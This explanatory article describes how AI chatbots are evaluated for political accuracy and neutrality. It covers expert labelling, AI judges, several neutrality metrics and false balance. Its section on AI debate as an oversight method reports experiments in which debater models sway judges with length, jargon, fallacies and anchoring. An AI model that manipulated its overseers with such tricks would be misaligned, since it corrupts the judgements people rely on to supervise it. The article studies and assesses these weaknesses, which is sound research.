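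The company interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information, and turned their methods into written guidelines. Specialists then applied the guidelines to sample answers, and the company revised the wording until the specialists' agreement stopped improving. For the final test sets, at least two specialists labelled each item, and a senior expert settled any disagreement. The company then adjusted the instructions of several AI judges, which do all the routine grading, until their verdicts came close to the experts' labels.

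They grade the quality of the cited sources, the accuracy of the claims, and neutrality. For accuracy, one model splits a response into separate claims, and another checks each claim, searching the web if necessary. For neutrality, the judge follows a flowchart that begins with the type of prompt. If a user asks for the case against a policy, for example, a one-sided answer passes and a refusal fails.

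### Where the experts agreed

Wilde and colleagues measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two fact-checkers each accept 80 of 100 claims. If they had chosen those verdicts at random, they would disagree on about 32 claims (100 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If they actually disagree on 16, alpha is 1 − 16 ÷ 32 = 0.5, even though they agreed on 84 claims.

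The table gives the results on the test sets. The F1 score, where 1 is perfect, measures how well the AI judge reproduced the experts' final labels, counting both the cases it missed and the ones it flagged wrongly.

| What the experts judged | Alpha between experts | F1 of the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the response is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
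| Which way a response that isn't neutral leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Whether evidence supports a claim | 0.39 | 0.75 |

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) explains the general method behind the test and sets a target alpha of at least 0.67. The experts passed that mark on neutrality but fell far short on factual claims. In *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI advertises 86% agreement between its judges and the experts, which seems to be the neutrality figure.

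The experts agreed less about facts than about political balance. From the experts' written reasons, Wilde and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could have read the same speeches and disagreed about whether they justify "most". The two councillors with different thresholds for accepting the jobs claim disagreed in the same way. If the experts had stated probabilities instead of choosing "true" or "false", some of their disagreement might have disappeared.

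Part of the gap may arise because alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance. Wilde and colleagues chose the factual claims so that about 20% were unsupported, and even random verdicts in that proportion would often match. If the two fact-checkers in the example had each accepted 50 of the 100 claims, the same 16 disagreements would have given an alpha of 0.68. The neutrality test would therefore get a higher alpha for the same number of disagreements if its passes and failures were more evenly balanced.

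A high alpha shows that experts can apply the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines can still be wrong. A rule that an answer is neutral if it gives each side the same number of words would push alpha close to 1, because experts would agree on the word counts. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that "Expert consensus is not the same as objective truth" and that another panel of equally qualified experts might have set different standards. When even a larger group of experts can't agree on a label, a majority vote decides it.

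In defence of using experts, they cite a 2009 paper in which Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that expert intuition is reliable when a subject has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. This finding is a good reason to trust a doctor's diagnosis or an editor's opinion of a source, but a weaker reason to trust an economist on the jobs claim, because she never finds out whether she was right.

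### Disputed claims count as true

The experts marked a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and true otherwise, even if it was ambiguous or legitimately disputed. Suppose one chatbot says the wage increase eliminated 500 jobs and another says it eliminated none. If both figures come from defensible studies, both claims count as true, although they contradict each other. Evans and colleagues would be stricter, since they consider it negligent to state flatly that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment.

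The rule lets experts grade answers without settling the dispute, and it doesn't penalize a model for giving a well-supported minority view. In 1984, a claim that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers would have passed if the experts had considered the question open. But on contested questions, the accuracy score only shows that a model has avoided clear errors. The experts also have to decide which disputes are legitimate, and people who disagree about minimum wages often disagree about whether that dispute is legitimate.

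A disputed claim that counts as true for accuracy can still fail on neutrality. When a user asked why fewer women than men enter the technology industry, xAI's Grok answered that differences in interests and "cognitive profiles" explain most of the gap. Forum AI lists this answer as a neutrality failure, but it would count as true for accuracy if the experts thought researchers legitimately disagree about the explanation. The grade for a disputed claim therefore depends mostly on the neutrality flowchart, which Forum AI keeps private.

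### How four chatbots did

The company tested four chatbots in May 2026. Newer models have since appeared, so the results are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a chatbot.

| Model | Neutral responses | Responses with no false claim | Average share of claims that were false | Lean of neutrality failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 3.07% | Left, 4.9 to 1 |
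| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 4.30% | Left, 12.7 to 1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8% | 91.1% | 0.85% | Left, 15.5 to 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 3.62% | Right, 4.2 to 1 |

ChatGPT was by far the most accurate but ranked third on neutrality. Claude cited the best sources, with an average score of 81.5 out of 100, but about four in ten of its responses contained a false claim. Many of the errors were small and checkable. For example, Gemini reported that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

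The share of responses with no false claim depends partly on how many claims each response makes. A smaller share of Grok's claims than of Claude's were false, but slightly more of Grok's responses contained at least one false claim, probably because Grok made 19 claims per response and Claude made 17.

The choice of AI judge may also have affected the ranking. The judge that checked claims ran partly on GPT-5.5, the same model as the ChatGPT version that came out far ahead on accuracy. A judge may miss a mistake that it has learned too. Searching the web should reduce this problem, and ChatGPT's lead is probably too large for shared mistakes to explain entirely, but a judge from another company would be a useful check.

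The judge also called too many claims false. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted. In 60% of these cases, the fact-checkers agreed with the judge or found a real ambiguity. In one, a chatbot had written that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. If the rejections that the experts had agreed with are included, about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were right or defensible.

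The most quoted result was that 90% of answers about elections failed in some way. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error. Most of the failing answers therefore contained no factual error, and failed only because they weren't neutral or cited sources such as state-controlled media.

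### AI judges with and without the answer

Developers often ask a model, rather than experts, whether an answer is correct. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how well this works on questions about perovskite solar cells. They used 755 questions, such as what the median efficiency of a group of cells is, and computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of real devices. Six AI systems wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

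Three models then judged every answer under three conditions. They were given the computed answer in the first, the passages the system had retrieved from scientific papers in the second, and only the question and the system's answer in the third. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how well each judge's verdicts agree with the computed ones and corrects for chance much as alpha does.

| Judge | With the computed answer | With retrieved passages | Question and answer only |
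|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

With the computed answer, Claude only had to compare two numbers, and it was almost always right. Without the computed answer, the retrieved passages barely helped, because eight passages aren't enough to work out the median of hundreds of papers. When the two smaller models saw only the question and the answer being graded, they ranked first the worst of the six systems, which answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

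A judge can accept about the right number of answers even when many of its verdicts are wrong. With the passages, Claude rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 204 would be correct, and Claude would reject about 68 of those and accept about 71 wrong ones. It would accept about 207 in total, so a developer who compared only the totals would think the judge was excellent.

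Claude did worst on the system that searched a database of device records. When it saw only the question and answer, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. Seeing the database queries cut this to 26.0%, because Claude could then spot errors such as using a mean instead of a median.

These are unusually hard conditions for a judge, and one that could run its own calculations on the device records would probably do much better. But the questions are easier to judge than contested ones in one important way, because someone can compute the correct answer. No one can give a judge the correct answer to the jobs claim, so judges of that claim always have to work without it, as Claude did when its kappa was below 0.6.

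AI judges also disagree with each other. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small models rate the same answers from 1 to 5, and agreement between them, measured by alpha, was only 0.235. When the judges weren't given the right answer, they rated correct answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32. When they were given it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

The ratings also changed when a judge saw what six other people supposedly thought of the question. Mistral-7B rated the same answer higher when all six supported the correct view and lower when all six supported a wrong one, while Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o did the opposite. A developer who lets the judge read a discussion along with the final answer may therefore be measuring the judge's reaction to the discussion.

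### Neutral as writers, partisan as judges

Radharapu and colleagues tested whether models that write balanced answers are also balanced judges, using five models from 2024 or earlier and their own benchmark of questions without consensus. When answering, each model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, it read a short case for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and could pick a winner or declare a tie.

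The models were mostly neutral as writers but declared far fewer ties as judges. Some verdicts were on matters of taste. For example, models favoured watching sport on television over going to the stadium because it is more convenient. Their neutrality as writers also depended partly on the prompt, since GPT-4o often took a side when it wasn't offered a neutral option.

A judge may pick a winner because that case is better written, not because the judge agrees with it. When the judges had to score each side separately, they often gave both the same score because both were well argued. But if a judge does favor one side, a model trained on its verdicts will learn to favor it too. If the judge prefers the case for vegetarianism 80% of the time, for example, the model will start recommending vegetarianism, even if the judge would tell a user who asked directly that the question is debatable.

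Radharapu and colleagues treat a tie as the right result for every question in the benchmark, though they accept that developers may sometimes want a model to take a stand. Models tended to say that cranberry juice doesn't help prevent urinary infections. That verdict isn't neutral, but better trials could show whether it is right, which they couldn't do for the verdict on watching sport.

### How debate is supposed to help

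In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for a judge to supervise models that know more than the judge does. Two models argue for different answers and attack each other's case, and the judge picks a winner, which gets the reward in training.

Suppose one debater argues that the wage increase eliminated 500 jobs and the other, citing a survey, argues that it eliminated none. The first points out that the survey covered only firms that were still open, so it missed every job lost at firms that closed. The judge only has to check whether the survey left out closed firms, which she can do without knowing how to estimate employment. If it did, the second debater has to give up the survey or invent another defence, which the first can then attack.

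The hope behind debate is that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, so that arguing for the truth is the best way to win. This requires the false side's argument to have a flaw that can be found. The judge must also recognise that flaw when someone points it out, and not be equally persuaded by imaginary flaws in the true side's argument.

### An experiment with COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with judges who already had strong views. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people whose views matched the scientific mainstream and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim true or false, discussed it with AI systems over three rounds, then judged it again.

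In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim and the judge could question either. In the other half, the judge talked to a single adviser, also GPT-4o, which argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. The table gives the share of correct judgements before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
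| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after talking to an adviser. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The difference was larger for mainstream judges mainly because the adviser made them less accurate. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% still gave the right answer at the end.

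The judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after talking to an adviser. Both scores are poor, since a judge who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25.

The comparison depends heavily on how often the adviser is right. Rahman and colleagues' results imply that 84% of final judgements were correct when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If people kept responding in the same way, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have beaten debate. A good current model would probably be right that often on well-studied medical claims. On contested questions, nobody knows how often a model is right, which is the best reason to have a second model argue against it.

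Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, about as often as the human judges. When it imitated the background and beliefs of individual participants, and the debaters also had this information, it was right after 78.5%. These results are encouraging for developers who want to automate judging, but GPT-4o might have answered many of the questions correctly without the debates.

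### An experiment with biased judges

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of this, with hypotheses and plans published in advance. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect.

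Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, using extra length, technical-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear first. The rewritten side was telling the truth in only some of the debates. The debaters could not invent evidence. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, earning a small bonus if they were right.

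On average, the rewriting made people 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The experiment probably overstates how well such techniques usually work. Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six AI judges, and kept it only if it moved at least one towards the rewritten side and none away. They also rewrote only one side at a time, and the effects might partly cancel out if both debaters learned the same tricks in training. But Liu and colleagues specified the tricks in instructions, and a model trained to win thousands of debates might find better ones.

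People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the second pair may simply have been harder. The two figures average 52%, barely better than chance, which suggests that these debates did little to help people.

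The 88 judges who correctly identified which side was using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of those who gave other explanations. The judges who cited physical evidence may have been better at solving mysteries anyway, but it would be easy to test whether a checklist that directs judges to the evidence improves their accuracy.

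### Debate on open questions

Both experiments could count correct judgements only because they had an answer key. The people who built the COVID-19 dataset had checked its claims against journal articles, and each detective story came with a solution. The COVID-19 claims were controversial among the public, but there was an accepted way to settle most of them. The debaters also received relevant sources, so the side arguing for the truth usually had good evidence to quote.

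In a debate about the jobs claim, each side would have a serious study to cite, and the judge may be unable to tell which estimate is better. A debate could still expose a plain mistake, such as a survey that missed the firms that closed. If neither side has made such a mistake, the judge may choose the more fluent speaker.

AI judges rarely avoid this by declaring a tie. When Radharapu and colleagues had models debate their set of questions without consensus, the judging model usually declared fewer ties than you would expect from how neutral it was when writing. The frequency of ties depended mainly on which model was judging and very little on which models had debated, which is some evidence that the judges were not responding much to the arguments.

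Researchers could test debate on questions closer to open ones by holding debates about disputed studies that another team is about to repeat. Informed people would disagree about the result, neither the debaters nor the judge could look it up, and the new study would later provide an answer. If judges predicted the results better after a debate than before, debate would have passed a much harder test than the one using COVID-19 claims.

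Even that test wouldn't cover the harm claim. Both debaters could get the payroll figures right and commit no fallacy. If a judge then picked a winner, her choice would reflect how much she cares about the three workers who lost their jobs.

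## Neutrality as a substitute for truth

A judge who picks a winner in a debate about the harm claim mostly reveals her own values. An evaluator can avoid this by grading whether an answer treats both sides fairly. She can ask people on each side what they think of the answer, count the views it represents, or compare it with the answer to a mirror-image question. These methods don't require knowing the correct answer, so she doesn't have to wait until someone establishes how many jobs a wage increase eliminated.

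Neutrality has other attractions. The US government wants the models it buys to be neutral, and the experts behind NewsBench agreed with each other much more about neutrality than about whether evidence supported a claim. Users seem to like neutrality too. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result.

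But neutrality has no agreed definition either. When Anthropic published a test for political bias, it admitted there was "no consensus on how to measure it" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

### Balanced approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang et al., 2026) defines the neutral answer as the one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval an answer gets from people on each side of an issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer, which has "maximum equal approval", is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

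In theory there is only one such level of approval. Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. So if approval varies smoothly and each side likes some answers better than the other side does, the two scores are equal at exactly one point.

Stray and colleagues tested this on 20 American issues, including whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. Five models answered every question in their usual way. For each question, GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer supporting each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. This produced 1,600 answers to 200 questions. Each of 7,434 people stated a position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated statements such as "I approve of this AI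 response" on a five-point scale. The researchers converted these ratings to scores from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Share of issues where it came closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
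| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The averages show why the definition needs both conditions. Grok's default answers have a gap of only 0.01, but both sides liked the balanced answers more, so Grok's are not on the frontier. GPT's default answers are on the frontier because liberals preferred them to the balanced ones, but their gap is 0.12. The balanced answers are on the frontier and also have a gap of only 0.01.

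Each side rated the balanced answers only 0.06 lower than answers written to agree with it. The difference was much larger on some issues, at 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on police funding. Stray and colleagues think these people objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same answer to a question about it. It doesn't show whether the answer is true, because Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values. They asked about taxing carbon, for example, but not about whether the climate is changing. Asking participants to rate accuracy might not have helped, because their ratings of approval, fairness and bias rose and fell together, and earlier research on news found that ratings of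 accuracy follow the same pattern.

### Coverage of views

An answer can also be neutral in the sense that it leaves nobody out. The Overton window is the range of views that people can express in public without seeming extreme, and a model has Overton pluralism if its answer includes every reasonable view in that range. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a score. They had 1,208 Americans write their own views on questions about politics and values, vote on each other's statements, and rate how well the answers of eight models represented their perspective. A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. An answer covers a view if the people in that group give it an average of at least 4 out of 5, and

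coverage = number of views covered ÷ number of views found.

A model's score is its average coverage over all 60 questions. On gun control, for example, the study found six views. An answer that represents only two of them, the view of the 61% who want stricter laws and a mixed position held by 5%, has a coverage of 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by the number of people who hold it, so this answer would get 0.66.

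The models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. A model that covered only one view on each question would have scored 0.169, while the pooled answers of all eight models would have scored 0.687. On the weighted score the models averaged 0.48, less than the 0.524 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more within large groups, since people who share a view can still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

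Covering many views is different from looking impartial. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage for seven of the models with ratings of political slant from an earlier study that used 15 of the same questions. Models that covered more views tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish this firmly, but a plausible explanation is that vague centrist answers avoid offending people while representing few people's views. Models also cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*.

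The score does not penalize an answer for including a false view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population agree with it. Their method finds views by grouping people, so in practice only popularity matters. Suppose a wage increase eliminated 500 jobs, and a survey finds four groups of people, who believe that it eliminated no jobs, eliminated 500, eliminated thousands, or created jobs. An answer that gives 500 and explains why the other three groups are wrong would probably score 0.25, while one that presents all four beliefs sympathetically could score 1.

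*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research up to October 2026, argues that a claim of good coverage needs evidence that the views covered are valid. An answer can be full of different views that nobody in the relevant population holds. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes a training method that could lead to such answers. The method rewards a model for matching a reference list of perspectives on each situation. A machine generated the original lists and people reviewed them, but a language model then added perspectives until every situation had at least five. If a situation has only two serious positions, the model earns part of its reward for repeating positions that aren't serious.

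Checking whether real people hold each view would remove the filler. But the belief that the wage increase eliminated no jobs would pass if enough people held it, so an evaluator who cares about truth also has to check the evidence for each view.

### Paired prompts

Developers mostly test neutrality without asking the public. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a model treats opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The model receives pairs of requests on the same topic, one from the left and one from the right, and an AI judge compares the responses. If a model writes a polished essay for a $15 minimum wage but only three hedged sentences against it, the pair fails. Anthropic also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

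According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, a news report on the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, two Claude models on 94% and 95%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Scores for acknowledging opposing views were far lower, with Claude Opus 4.1 the highest at 46%. A model can therefore treat the sides equally by arguing each case without mentioning the other.

It could also pass by inventing equally impressive studies for both essays, because the judge compares the responses with each other and not with the evidence.

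The result depends partly on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer separately. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI judge looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and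 GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score 0.

Under these rules, one-sided coverage is a fault only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so the judge has to decide whether a question is open before it can measure neutrality. Grading answers one at a time can also miss a double standard. For example, a model might require strong evidence that wage increases reduce employment but accept weak evidence that they don't. A judge that sees only the first answer would find the model careful.

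Both companies' tests are from late 2025. Anthropic's later *Election safeguards update* describes rewarding balanced treatment in training and adding explicit instructions on neutrality to every conversation on its website.

### Training for symmetry

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for double standards that appear only when someone compares answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, and offered to criticise specific doctrines and movements instead.

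A model scores high on sentiment consistency if its tone and framing are the same for both topics in a pair, and high on helpfulness consistency if it gives direct, substantial answers about both. Either score is easy to game on its own. A model that hedges about everything scores well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness, while a model that enthusiastically adopts whatever slant the user wants does the reverse.

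Their training therefore rewards both. On some prompts, an AI judge rates only how helpful the response is. On others, it rates where the response falls between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 3 gets the highest reward, but the reward is also multiplied by the judge's helpfulness rating, so a balanced answer without content gets little. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised a 14-billion-parameter model's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the leading models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%.

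Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's published pairs. Their model scored 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91% and GPT-5.5 90%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53%. Grok 4 had scored 96% in Anthropic's own run, so either Grok had changed a great deal between versions or the two runs weren't comparable.

Rewarding the midpoint is reasonable for tone, but it can make an answer less accurate. Suppose the left-leaning sample says a wage increase eliminated no jobs, the right-leaning one says it eliminated 500, and the correct number is 500. A judge that rewarded the midpoint would score an answer of about 250 highest. Phan and colleagues say their training targets only the contested gap between the two sides and leaves consensus positions alone. They also warn that the midpoint on an issue is not always the consensus position, and that a model would learn any imbalance in the sample answers. Someone must still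 decide which differences between the samples are matters of framing and which are errors.

### Counting arguments in chatbots' answers

The most widely discussed test of 2026 appeared in the Washington Post. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) put more than two dozen political questions from the earlier study of slant to six models. The instructions limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Post then asked every question five times to check that the answers were stable, and used another model to classify the repeated answers.

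The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, shows how much these figures depend on the method. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments under each condition.

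| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

Thirty words leave little room for two arguments, and the instructions called the answer an "essay", which may have prompted the models to argue one side. The replication doesn't show that the models are neutral, though, because an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Under a stricter scoring that looked for any preference, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's leaned left.

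In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found that format had a similar effect on an older model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave balanced answers when it could freely complete a sentence such as "Medicare for All would". By contrast, many studies that report a left-wing lean make models agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer.

Judges can also apply the same definition very differently. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, gave four AI judges a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy and had them rate pairs of articles about 1,394 politicians. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25% neutral. All four judges, including Grok, still rated Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, less neutral than Wikipedia. An evaluator can therefore trust such a comparison more than any one judge's percentage.

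### Whether neutrality is possible

Some of these difficulties may have no solution. In a 2025 conference paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible and not always desirable. People disagree about what is neutral, and a model's training data, its design and its conversations with users all introduce bias. Someone has to choose which views to include, their order and their wording, and each choice helps one side or another. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem, because a refusal also has effects.

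Stray and colleagues accept that an AI system can't avoid taking some view. They argue that a machine that never changed anyone's political opinions would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind, even though it might seem perfectly neutral. They write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They suggest eight techniques, some for single answers, some for systems and one for the market. For example, a model can refuse to answer, present several reasonable views or be open about its bias, and the public can have a choice of systems with different leanings.

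This is sensible advice, and the impossibility of perfect neutrality is no reason to give up on it. But different measures of neutrality can disagree about which of two models is more neutral. Among the seven models rated on both coverage and perceived slant, those that covered more views tended to look less neutral, so a developer who promises to make a model "more neutral" has to say by which measure.

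Critics also object that a middle position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. Their reply works better when the stronger side has more people than when it has more wealth or influence. If employers and low-paid workers have equal weight in the score, the employers can still pay for the research that both sides read.

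### When the evidence is lopsided

The case against neutrality is strongest where the evidence clearly favours one side. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), for example, examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it. Equal attention may have been reasonable in some of the early articles, since the evidence was weaker in 1988. But by 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

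The journalists were following a professional rule to report both sides of a dispute. Each article could quote its sources accurately and still give readers the false impression that scientists were evenly divided. This is false balance, and an AI system that follows the same rule can produce it for far more people. When Schaul asked whether American forces should seize foreign land for its resources, Gemini gave both sides and was the only model to include an argument in favour. That question is mainly about values, so Gemini's answer didn't misstate any evidence, but it made a position with little support in either party look like one side of a normal debate.

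Tariffs are a harder case. The replication on LessWrong points out that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and that most Republicans used to cite it. The party's position has since changed but the evidence hasn't, so a test that codes doubts about tariffs as left-leaning will now count an accurate answer as biased. A developer would have to make the model less accurate to pass the test again.

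Stray and colleagues offer two replies to the charge of false balance. First, they argue that most real controversies involve values as well as facts, because people also differ about which sources to trust. Second, leaving out a belief that is common enough to create a recognisable controversy may drive the people who hold it away from a shared source of information. These are good reasons for a model to explain what opponents of climate policy believe, but not to present the belief that natural fluctuations alone explain the warming as equally well supported.

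### A popular falsehood and an unpopular truth

An example with invented approval scores shows how a measure of neutrality can select the wrong answer. A city raises its minimum wage, and the increase eliminates 500 jobs, mostly at small local restaurants. Supporters of the increase believe that it eliminated almost none, while opponents believe that it eliminated thousands. A user asks what happened to jobs, and two models reply:

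| Answer | True? | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It cost some jobs, nearly all of them at big national chains." | No | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| "It eliminated about 500 jobs, mostly at small local restaurants." | Yes | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Supporters can accept the false answer because it puts the blame on companies that could have afforded the higher wages, and opponents like it because it includes the job losses. Supporters reject the true answer. Neither answer is more popular than the other with both sides, so both are on the frontier, and the false answer wins because its gap is smaller. The same thing can happen when both sides share a mistake. In polls by the research group KFF in the 2010s, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid made up a quarter or more of the federal budget, when the actual share was about 1%. An answer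 of "about a quarter" might well have pleased both parties.

Stray and colleagues accept that approval is not the same as truth, but expect approved answers to be true more often than this example suggests. People object to misleading arguments from the other side, so an answer that relies on them should lose approval. They cite evidence that a similar process, in which people from opposing sides check claims, works well for fact-checking. In the example, an opponent who knew which restaurants had closed would mark the false answer down. But this works only if someone knows the facts and has a reason to object, and nobody has that reason when a falsehood suits both sides. Stray and colleagues leave the relationship between approval and truth to future research. One test would be to repeat their study on factual questions with known answers and check how often the answer with maximum equal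 approval is true.

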